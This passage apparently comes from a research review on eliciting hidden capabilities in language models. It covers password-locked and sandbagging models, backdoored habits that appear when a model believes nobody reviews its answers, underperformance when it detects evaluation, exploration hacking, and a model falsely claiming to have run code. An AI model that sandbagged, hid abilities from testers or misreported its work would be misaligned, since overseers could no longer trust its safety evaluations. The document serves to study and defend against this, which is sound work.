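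*Bits That Count* (2026) presents the companion experiments to this theory, which covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock much of its best performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues report that the patterns held for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and that shuffling the labels brought the total close to zero.

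Nobody can be sure which abilities an ordinary model learned in pretraining, so it is hard to check a measure that claims to detect them. In the most useful experiment, researchers therefore taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, before measuring how it learned the target task. After this preparation, the task's pattern changed from that of a new skill to that of a latent one, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of about 10 to 100.

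This is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference. It is less clear how well the measure would classify unfamiliar cases, where a model may have been trained on half of what a task needs, or on all of it only once. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Donoway and colleagues say that reinforcement learning would need further theory.

### Training a handful of weights

If revealing an ability takes only a few bits, a model should need very few adjustable weights to store them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning a small number of randomly chosen parameters and measuring how much of the usual improvement remained:

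share of gap recovered = (score with few parameters − base score) / (score with full fine-tuning − base score)

If full fine-tuning raises a base model's score from 30% to 80%, and training only 50 parameters raises it from 30% to 55%, then training those 50 parameters produces half the gain of full fine-tuning.

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Recovery followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including models trained to reason. These parameter counts are upper limits, since training better-chosen parameters might recover as much with fewer.

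A hundred parameters stored at 32 bits each can hold at most 400 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. Fine-tuning can't have fit the facts of a whole subject into that space. The 95% result is weaker evidence that the model already had the knowledge, because ten thousand parameters could in principle hold 40,000 bytes, enough for several thousand words, though training rarely stores information that efficiently.

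A few parameters can still change a general tendency, such as how a model formats its answers or how readily it answers "yes". Correcting such tendencies, as Villuri and colleagues did by adjusting a single threshold, may account for part of the recovered gap. These corrections reveal an ability the model already had, but they provide little evidence of how much knowledge it had stored.

The method also treats performance after full fine-tuning as the upper limit. If full fine-tuning doesn't bring out some of the facts a model has stored, the model can recover 100% of the gap and still fail to produce those facts.

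### Comparing a model with controls

Some tasks are easy to learn from scratch, so fast learning alone doesn't prove that a model already had some of the ability. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) address this by applying the same fine-tuning to a control model that lacks the behaviour. They study what models tend to do in rare circumstances rather than what models know, but the reasoning is similar.

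Kane and colleagues fine-tune a model for 100 steps on examples that openly show the behaviour, updating only a random fraction of the trainable weights. Every ten steps or so, a language model scores how strongly the behaviour shows in answers to new prompts. Because some behaviours are harder to learn than others, they then divide this score by the one the model reaches when all the trainable weights can change. If the model comes close to its full score with few weights and the control doesn't, it probably had the behaviour already.

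They first tried this on five versions of Qwen3-8B in which they had planted a bad habit, such as leaving out safety warnings, that appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answer. Ten kinds of trick prompt failed to distinguish these models from controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights succeeded. In all five cases, the model with the planted habit showed it more strongly after fine-tuning than its control did.

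The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Earlier research had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. With 5% of the weights, the model reached 64% of its full score on this behaviour. It reached 0% on two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in it, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. These two served as controls within the same model, which is useful when no comparable model exists.

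The method depends on choosing the right fraction of weights, because no model learns anything with too few and every model learns the behaviour with too many, which removes the difference. The best range was 3% to 10% for most of the planted habits, but 10% to 50% for one of them and 15% to 25% for Gemma 3's tendency to express distress in long conversations. A tester who tries many fractions and reports the one with the largest difference could find a difference by chance. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives a false alarm or misses a real behaviour. The tester also needs to know which behaviour to look for.

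These experiments don't show that the method would work for stored facts. All the models could produce the behaviours if asked, whereas a model that has never stored a fact can produce it only by luck.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Another approach is to accept that fine-tuning teaches, and to fine-tune all the models on the same relevant data before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who propose this, argue that one family of models may otherwise seem better than another only because its developers trained it on more material resembling the test. After they fine-tuned the models this way, most of the abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models no longer appeared suddenly.

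Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the approach on 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, using Kendall's tau:

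tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the preparation to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked about 88% of pairs of models in the same order, on average, instead of 76%. The change was especially large for Natural Questions, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

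Zhang and colleagues call what the prepared models show "potential". They also ranked the base models by how well each predicted recent text before any fine-tuning, and this ranking agreed well with the later test results (0.78 on average). The differences in potential therefore seem to come largely from pretraining.

Potential still depends on both what a model has stored and how quickly it learns. A model that knew little about a subject but learned well from 50,000 examples could outrank one that knew more. Agreement between rankings also doesn't show how much knowledge fine-tuning misses. If the same recipe made every model lose a fifth of the facts it could recall, all the scores would be too low but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking is mainly what someone needs to choose a model to adapt for a new product, but deciding whether a model is safe to release requires knowing how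 much it can do. Zhang and colleagues recommend also testing models without preparation, to see how they would perform if released as they are.

Equal preparation also requires suitable training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

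Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model first trains on that example with reinforcement learning, which mainly teaches it the format. It then trains on the test questions without their answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the most common one among its attempts. To check that models weren't just adapting to those particular questions, they trained on half of the test and scored the models on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

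Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning had reported scores averaging 27 points above the base model's. When Wang and Heckel gave the base model and the fine-tuned versions the same preparation, the difference almost vanished. Since the preparation included only one known answer, it could not have taught the base model much new maths. So most of the earlier fine-tuning apparently made existing ability easier to use.

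One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which kept its lead. Its developers had trained it on a stronger model's output, so it could learn new methods from that model. This is consistent with some fine-tuning revealing abilities and some teaching them, though the experiment can't show exactly what DeepSeek-R1-Distill learned.

### Controls for a test of stored facts

Facts allow a control that skills do not. A skill carries over from one question to the next, so a tester can't keep it out of the fine-tuning data while training on the task. Most facts don't carry over. If a tester fine-tunes a model on the makers of 200 buses and it then names the makers of 200 others, it must either have stored them in pretraining or have guessed them. Several controls can help to tell which:

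- Use disjoint facts, with neither the tested facts nor their answers in the fine-tuning data. The model can still use patterns in names.
- Fine-tune a control model that can't have stored the facts. A network with random weights will pick up simple patterns, as in the experiments with BERT. A similar model that finished pretraining before the buses came out is better, because it can make more educated guesses. If the main model names 60% of the makers and this control names 25%, guessing could account for roughly 25 points of the score.
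- Limit the data, and repeat the test with several dataset sizes. An improvement that arrives after ten examples is harder to attribute to teaching than one that needs 10,000.
- Limit the number of trained weights. If a few hundred are enough, they can't contain much new information.
- Shuffle the answers in the fine-tuning data. If the model still improves, the examples probably taught it only the format and which makers are common. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because wrong answers may also have damaged its recall.

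All of these guard against overestimating what a model knew before fine-tuning, but they don't recover facts that fine-tuning fails to reveal. A tester who applies them strictly may therefore underestimate the model's stored knowledge even more.

### A matter of degree

Few real cases are likely to be as clear as 1.8 bits against 90, and no agreed number of bits separates revealing from teaching. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how gradual the change from one to the other can be. They applied the same reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages of the training of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-weight model, using arithmetic problems written as short stories. Two checkpoints that started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

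Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers in some runs and gave rewards at random in others, so the random rewards contained no information about which answers were right. Random rewards still strengthen some of the model's own ways of answering by chance, and if these are useful, its accuracy can rise. The table shows the average change after 500 training steps.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Change with correct rewards | Change with random rewards |
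|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | Very low | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens) | 2.5% | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Just after the switch to selected texts | 13.5% | Large gains | +26.8 points |

The early checkpoint could not learn the task from either kind of reward. The last checkpoint improved a lot without being told which answers were right, so it must already have had much of the ability it needed. In a related experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. With random rewards, the best run of a slightly later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but no run got above 23% without the instruction.

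But the results with random rewards are erratic. The average gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of eight runs. Across 12 checkpoints from this last stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. A tester who tried random rewards once and saw no improvement could not conclude that the model lacked the ability.

The checkpoint from the end of pretraining is the hardest to classify. Its score rose from near zero to about 82% when training included feedback on which of its answers were right, but barely improved without that feedback. It had presumably learned arithmetic and how to read a story problem, but could not yet combine them reliably. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to combine them, or strengthened something it already did occasionally. Mao and colleagues avoid choosing between these explanations by measuring "reachability", the best average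 performance a model can reach with a given kind and amount of training and given information.

At the same point in pretraining, fine-tuning can also bring out one ability much more than another. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, rewarding correct answers brought OLMo 2 to 97.5% on questions about invented facts but only to 8.5% on the arithmetic problems. A tester who finds that a little training brings out one ability therefore can't assume it would bring out another.

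## Does fine-tuning uncover capabilities that were deliberately hidden?

An elicitation method is hard to check on an ordinary model, because nobody knows the model's best possible score. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability they have already measured. They train a model to perform badly except under a condition they choose, then try to restore the ability without using that condition. Success is easy to measure:

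share of gap recovered = (score after elicitation − hidden score) / (true score − hidden score)

This works like the gap measure in the previous section, but its upper limit doesn't come from fine-tuning, so it can show when fine-tuning falls short of that limit.

When researchers deliberately hide a capability in a model, fine-tuning usually recovers nearly all of the lost performance, often with very few examples. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reveal abilities that later training has suppressed, but much weaker evidence that it can reveal facts the model originally stored in an awkward form.

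### Password-locked models

Most of this research uses password-locked models, which show an ability only when a set string appears in the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced them. They built each one from an open model with about 7 billion weights, in three steps:

1. Collect good answers to a set of problems, usually from a version of the model tuned for the task.
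2. Collect poor answers to the same kind of problem from a weaker model, usually one with 1 billion weights.
3. Fine-tune the model to give good answers when the prompt contains the password and poor ones when it doesn't.

The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most training prompts without the password contained some other phrase, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model had to distinguish the password from other added text.

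Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to new problems, without the password. On three tasks that needed long answers (programming, competition maths and explaining faults in code), a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability. On MMLU, where the answer is one letter, it took a few hundred. A worked solution contains far more information than a choice among four options, which carries at most 2 bits.

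Fine-tuning to restore one hidden ability usually restored others. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to answer well in each of several subjects only when given that subject's password, then fine-tuned it on 512 demonstrations from just one subject. In most cases the other subjects recovered as fully as if the demonstrations had covered them all, though results varied among MMLU subjects. The model had apparently learned something close to a general tendency to answer badly, which training on one subject could remove.

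Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden ability. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in a similar way, by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the code-fault task, even correct demonstrations left the locked models below those scores. Training on answers from the strong version of the same model closed the gap, which fits the earlier finding that models recall more after training on answers they wrote themselves.

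Testers with no good demonstrations can still use reinforcement learning if they can score the model's answers. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers per round and fine-tuned it on the best 64. After 50 rounds, the model had recovered most of its ability in programming and in explaining faults. It did much worse in maths, because the weak model it was imitating solved so few problems that there was little to reward. Yang and colleagues gave the same explanation for failing to improve recall on SimpleQA.

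These locks may have been easy to undo because fine-tuning had added them to a finished model. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with only 18 million weights to depend on the password from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but still only a small amount.

### One demonstration in larger models

The UK AI Security Institute repeated the test on much larger models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on an evaluation, on purpose or because of training. The study used two locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B and several honest models, which had no lock. One locked model, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string.

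Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a single transcript of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 solving a problem from the test. They trained on the transcript many times and kept the version that scored best. This removed the lock in every case. Cedar always scored higher after the training than it had with its password. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking puzzles, although its password had raised its score by only 13.

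Removing the lock can't explain the extra 22 points. Choosing the best version by its test score inflates the result somewhat. The transcript may also have taught Oak a better approach, or brought out an ability that the password didn't unlock. The score with the password is therefore a convenient reference point, but a model's true limit may be higher.

Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on very hard science questions, and another gained as much on reasoning puzzles. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the transcript. In the previous section's sense, the transcript was teaching the models to win. A large gain after one demonstration is therefore poor evidence that anyone had hidden an ability. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know how well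 a model can perform, because they would use the higher score either way.

Training on one task helped with others only if the lock covered both. Training Cedar on a single transcript from the science test raised its score by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and by 41 points at noughts and crosses. Oak's score on the hacking puzzles did not improve after training on other tasks. Those tasks were outside its lock, so training on them did not require any change in how it handled the puzzles. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that recovery spread widely, but the subjects they trained on were also locked.

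Two approaches that needed fewer resources worked poorly. Changing the prompt raised some honest models' scores as much as it raised the locked models' scores, and different models responded to different prompts. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not raise the locked models' scores, and it lowered most scores.

### Prompting, steering and editing

Fine-tuning changes the weights and needs correct answers to train on, so researchers have looked for alternatives. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering. Steering usually means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's hidden states to push it towards some behaviour. They also built a tougher kind of lock with circuit-breaking, a form of training that scrambles the model's hidden states as well as changing its answers when the password is missing.

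On multiple-choice questions, prompting restored the hidden ability under both kinds of lock, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible and report that combining methods seems to help.

Steering may have failed because of how they did it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set part of the hidden state to a chosen value instead of adding to it. They first average a model's hidden states when it answers well and when it answers badly, and treat the difference as a direction, v. Every hidden state h has a position along this direction, h·v. The method replaces that position with t, the average position when the model answers well:

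new h = h − (h·v)v + tv

The rest of the hidden state stays the same. In a locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position was −28 without the password and +68 with it. Moving it gradually from −28 to +68 had almost no effect until about 61% of the way along, at roughly +31, where accuracy rose sharply. Le and colleagues explain the earlier failure by this threshold, since a push that stops short of it has almost no effect. Even moving the position to zero covers only 29% of the distance.

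They tested the method on school science questions in eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password. The table shows the average share recovered in five of the models.

| Model | Position set to the unlocked value | Position set to zero | Fine-tuning |
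|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 34% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 6% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 68% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 25% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 101% | 100% |

The method also recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap in three of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released.

But the comparison with fine-tuning favors the new method, because Le and colleagues used the password to get the examples of good answers they needed to find the direction and the unlocked value. Two to five pairs of examples are enough, and they can come from a harmless subject. A direction found with school science questions also restored withheld knowledge of hazardous biology. But a tester facing an unknown lock would have no such examples, and a version of the method that didn't use the password recovered only about 28% of the gap. Directions also transferred poorly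 between types of underperformance. One found by instructing a model to answer badly recovered almost nothing when training had created the lock.

The method failed on a small circuit-broken model. The edit left accuracy slightly lower than before, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since with the password it did almost as well as it had before the lock. Hofstätter and colleagues had more success fine-tuning their own circuit-broken models, so the outcome probably depends on the details of the lock and the training.

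### When a few demonstrations are too few

More recent work casts doubt on how reliable fine-tuning is when demonstrations are scarce. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer. They recorded which heads' outputs rose and fell together when a model answered honestly and when it underperformed. Some heads lost many of their links to related heads when the model underperformed. Switching these heads off restored part of the hidden ability, and training a small adjustment to each of them restored more.

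In one experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to underperform and used ordinary fine-tuning to train it on four correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Over five runs, its accuracy on MMLU averaged 63.6%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. With sixteen answers, the average rose to 73.8% and the standard deviation fell to 2 points. A single run with four answers could easily have led an evaluator to conclude that the model knew much less than it did.

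Fine-tuning also did badly on two of the password-locked models from Hofstätter and colleagues. The table compares its average accuracy with that of two other methods.

| Method | Locked Mistral, base | Locked Mistral, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Small adjustments to selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |

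A prompt with five examples beat fine-tuning by about 30 points or more. The studies in which one demonstration was enough mostly used long worked solutions, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this one. Greenblatt and colleagues also needed hundreds of examples when each answer was a single letter. Tests of factual knowledge tend to have short answers, so they are closer to the single-letter case.

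### Capabilities that training was meant to remove

Developers sometimes use fine-tuning to try to remove an ability. If fine-tuning only hides the ability, a little more training should bring it back. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, examined what fine-tuning does inside very small models.

Jain and colleagues pretrained a model to count how often letters appeared in a string, with far more practice on "a" than on "b". They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always contained one more "b" than "a". The model appears to have learned to count the "a"s as before and add one, which gave the right answer every time. It stopped giving the correct count of "a", but that ability returned when they removed 5 to 15 neurons. A linear probe could also still read the number of "a"s from the hidden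 states. They call the added part a wrapper, a thin layer of new behaviour over an ability that is still intact. Fine-tuning at higher learning rates changed the model more deeply.

They found something similar in models that wrote short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again and compared them with a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. Two of the models started with twists in 12% of their stories, as did the control, so they give the fairest comparison. After 300 steps of training, the share was 69% and 81% in those two models and 44% in the control.

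In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used each of eight published methods to make Llama-3-8B forget biology that someone could misuse. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about that biology fell from 70% to between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best of five prompting attacks raised these scores to between 27% and 39%. Attacks that changed the model's weights or hidden states raised them to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods, and fine-tuning could undo the forgetting within 16 steps. The eighth method held the score to 36%, but it damaged much more than the model's knowledge of biology, leaving it barely able to write fluently.

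A tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that most of this knowledge was gone. But the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, so they may have taught some of it again. Later studies controlled for this in different ways:

- *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained models on paragraphs about the erased subjects, leaving out direct answers to the test questions. Accuracy still recovered, though a model might have inferred some answers from the paragraphs.
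- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten facts came back after training on text about other people or things in the same format. Text about the right subjects in a different format did not restore them.
- *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) used a small artificial model, in which even unrelated training could bring erased knowledge back. The weights mostly moved back along the path by which the erasure had changed them.

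The second result is the most convincing, because facts about one person give no information about another. It also fits Dang and colleagues' finding that damage to recall spreads mainly through similar wording.

Long enough fine-tuning can destroy an ability. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned it on a version with some rules deleted, and measured how quickly it could relearn them. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer relearning took. Relearning slowed even while a linear probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. By the end of fine-tuning, the network's representation of the rules had disappeared, and it relearned most levels of the grammar more slowly than a network starting from random weights.

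### Planted locks and natural gaps

A password lock leaves an ability intact and adds a rule about when the model uses it. Fine-tuning has to change only that rule, which may be why one demonstration can restore performance on thousands of problems. Some unintended gaps between what a model knows and what it shows probably have a similar cause. For example, Chen and colleagues' medical model still had most of the trivia it seemed to have forgotten. Results from locked models are a fairly good guide to gaps like this one, which come from later training.

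Results on deliberately hidden capabilities are a poor guide to whether fine-tuning can recover facts that pretraining tied to the wrong cue, as in the biography experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li. In those experiments, each fact depended on its own combination of cues, so there was no general rule for fine-tuning to undo, and training a model to retrieve one fact did little to help it retrieve the others.

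Greenblatt and colleagues note that they had trained their models to do well on each task shortly before testing them, which probably made good answers easier to bring out than in a model that had never practised the task. They expect fine-tuning to need more examples when nobody has hidden the ability on purpose. Some of their locks were also fragile, since on two of the four tasks even training on a few of the poor answers slightly raised accuracy.

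Le and colleagues came a little closer to natural conditions by using reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested they were being evaluated. Their edit recovered 95% to 101% of the gap when the models only had to choose an option. When a model had learned to underperform on written answers, the edit failed in three of four runs unless it also damaged the writing. A capable model might also resist the training meant to bring out its abilities, and a simple password lock can't test for that.

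## How should tests for dangerous capabilities allow for the gap?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it is capable enough to need extra safeguards. The developer usually sets a threshold, such as a good human expert's score on a test of laboratory knowledge, and checks whether the model reaches it. To be confident that the model is below the threshold, the developer needs an upper bound on what it can do, but elicitation gives only a lower bound.

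In an invented example, a developer decides to add extra safeguards if its model reaches a threshold of 60% on 1,000 questions about laboratory work. It fine-tunes the model on similar questions, gets a score of 52%, and adds a margin of 5 points in case fine-tuning has missed something. The total of 57% is below the threshold, so the developer releases the model without the safeguards. But the model has stored the answers to another 120 questions, and a skilled user can get them with better prompts, which raises the score above the threshold, to 64%.

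The developer followed a simple rule:

treat the model as below the threshold only if score + margin < threshold

If a model scores 52% against a threshold of 60%, a shortfall of 8 points is enough to make the verdict wrong, and a 5-point margin doesn't cover it. A 12-point shortfall would make the verdict wrong at 52%, but not at 30%, which is too far below the threshold, or at 65%, which is already above it. Extra elicitation is therefore most useful when a score is just below a threshold.

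Asking more questions reduces random error but not the shortfall. With 1,000 questions, chance could move the score by about 3 points in either direction, and with 10,000, by about 1 point. Either way, the score would still be 12 points too low, which makes the model look safer than it is.

### Choosing a margin

The gaps measured in studies of factual knowledge can't simply be added to a score. The probes that Gekhman and colleagues trained had an average K 40% higher than the best external method's. Raising a score of 52% by 40% would give 73%, well above the threshold. But using the same probes to choose answers improved accuracy by only 2.5 points, which would give 54.5%, well below the threshold. K measures how well a method ranks answers, so a 40% increase in K can't be converted into a number of extra right answers.

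Those results also come from models with 7 to 9 billion weights that gave short answers to obscure questions without reasoning first. A current model in a safety test may reason at length, run code and search the web. Some of these aids would help it recover facts the small models missed, but a task with many steps would also give it more chances to fail.

The developer could set a better margin by testing the same model on several harmless subjects that resemble the dangerous one. It would fine-tune the model on each subject in the usual way, then put far more effort into prompting, reasoning and reinforcement learning and measure how much the score rises. If the scores on five subjects rose by 2, 3, 3, 6 and 9 points, the average rise would be 4.6 points. Adding the average to the model's 52% gives 56.6%, which passes, but adding the largest rise gives 61%, which fails.

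The largest rise is the safer margin, because five subjects are too few to show how bad the shortfall can get. But it covers only what the extra effort recovered, so it would be too small if every method missed the same facts or if the model underperformed only on the dangerous subject.

### What a person could bring out and what the model might do in use

Knowledge that a model doesn't show in a test can cause harm in two ways that call for different tests. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls these tests human-bounding and generalisation-bounding elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates how much a person could get out of a model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates what the model might do in ordinary use, where something it encounters may bring out dangerous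 behaviour that it never showed in the test.

Both kinds of test use a stand-in that has to be at least as dangerous as what it replaces. A red team, a group of people who try to make the model do harm, stands in for a malicious user. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to try the same thing. The stand-in for the model is a version that testers have made to behave as badly as the real one plausibly might.

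A fact stored in a model helps a malicious user only if they can extract it and recognise it as correct. Someone who samples 256 answers and gets one right gains little if they can't tell which. A hacker can often run each attempt and keep the one that works. Pass@k is therefore a reasonable measure of risk for hacking, but it may exaggerate the risk for facts that an attacker can't check. Facts that only a probe can find hardly help a malicious user when the developer keeps the weights private.

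When the concern is the model's own behaviour, the most important facts are those it recalls in some ordinary contexts but not in the test. A popular model receives far more varied prompts in a day than any tester can write, and some will contain the cue that the test lacked, much as the source article did in the experiments by Calderon and colleagues. Facts that the model recalls only after fine-tuning matter less here, because nobody is fine-tuning it. Sandbagging matters a great deal, because a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test would show its full ability in ordinary use.

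Elicitation is only one place where an evaluation can go wrong. Redwood divides a capability evaluation into four steps: choosing a measure of risk, building a task that stands in for it, eliciting the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolating to the real risk. For example, researchers worried that a model will hide security flaws in a company's code might give it practice problems, have a red team prompt it to attempt the most promising attacks, and use the results to estimate how many flaws it would insert over months of use. Recovering every stored fact would improve the third step, but the final estimate could still be far off if the practice problems were unlike the company's work.

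### Open weights and later methods

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, probe it or edit its hidden states, and the developer can't withdraw it. New elicitation methods will also work on old copies. If better methods added 3 points a year to the invented score of 52%, the model would exceed the 60% threshold in the third year. If the weights were private, the developer could repeat the test each year and add safeguards before then. Redwood recommends regular retesting for models that stay on secure servers, and doubts that any test could substitute for the whole machine-learning research community.

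In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an open-weight model in two ways that an attacker might use, to estimate the worst case for its release. The first was reinforcement learning that rewarded only helpfulness, which removed the model's refusals without making it less capable. The second aimed to make the model perform as well as possible in particular dangerous subjects. For this, they collected training data on each subject, taught the model to use tools such as a web browser, and had it make several attempts at a problem and choose among them.

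The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models from other developers and of o3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private. Overall, the specially trained models scored below o3. Their scores are much better evidence than a score from an ordinary released model, because the researchers had tried to raise them by the same means an attacker would use. The comparison with other open models also shows how much a release would add to what attackers can already get. These tests can't show what later methods will bring out of the same weights.

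### Long tasks

In a task with many steps, small failures of recall compound. If a job depends on five facts and the model recalls each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it recalls all five 59% of the time. If the probability is 0.8, it recalls all five only 33% of the time, so a 10-point drop in recall of each fact causes a 26-point drop on the task. But if the model can tell when it has failed and start again, three attempts raise its chance of recalling all five from 33% to 70%. Being able to look up the facts would remove most of the problem.

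Long tasks also give a model more chances to come across a useful cue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests and safeguards, describes a hacking test in which the model received a description of a known security flaw and failed to exploit it. The model then recalled a different published flaw from memory and exploited that one instead. OpenAI gives this as a reason the test scores may be too high, because the model had probably learned about old flaws in training. They may well be too high as a measure of general skill, but a model that remembers an old flaw can still use it to attack a computer that nobody has updated. A quiz about the original flaw would not have revealed that capability.

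Redwood raises a harder case, where a future model might keep learning as it works and become much better at a job after a month. Developers may not be able to train a model on month-long tasks, so they couldn't bring out this ability by fine-tuning or easily tell if the model was holding it back.

### Comparing the methods

The easiest serious option is to prompt a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to comply with every request. Developers can use the same version for tests in every subject. Redwood says that before relying on it, a developer should list the behaviours that might lower the score, such as reluctance to cause harm, imitating what a person would say, and sandbagging, and then argue that helpful-only training removes them. This argument is plausible for reluctance, as long as the training includes some dangerous requests, but less plausible for a model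 that sandbags on a single subject, because the training might never cover that subject.

Helpful-only training also doesn't help when a model fails to recall a fact rather than refusing to give it. Testers can recover some of these facts by letting the model reason before it answers and by putting related material in the prompt.

Fine-tuning a model for the specific dangerous task goes further, but someone has to write expert examples, and if the training succeeds, the developer has to secure a model more dangerous than the original. Poor examples can also hold the model back. Redwood points out that on one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one left to work in its own way.

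Sandbagging could survive this training too. In Redwood's example, a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model underperforms only on one of the test tasks, such as secretly cooperating with other AI systems, the training may not change that. A model might also distinguish the example answers from its own, imitate them in training, and underperform again when it writes its own answers. One remedy is to build the examples from a mixture of the model's text and human text, switching at irregular points so that the model can't predict which comes next.

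Besides these weaknesses, fine-tuning on ordinary facts can damage recall and does little for facts tied to the wrong cue. Fine-tuning can also teach the ability it was meant to reveal. Whether the ability was taught or revealed hardly matters for a malicious user with the same data and access, because the result is equally dangerous. It matters more for a model that nobody will modify, since teaching the ability would raise the score and overstate the risk.

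Reinforcement learning recovered more facts than supervised fine-tuning in several of the comparisons described earlier. It doesn't need expert examples, but it does need a way to score answers. A program can check whether an attack on a test computer worked, whereas checking a new biological design would take laboratory work, which could itself be dangerous. Reinforcement learning also strengthens only the strategies a model tries. A model could deliberately avoid its best strategies so that training never rewards them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood thinks people could often counter this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model carries it out competently. This would be harder when people don't know which strategies suit the model.

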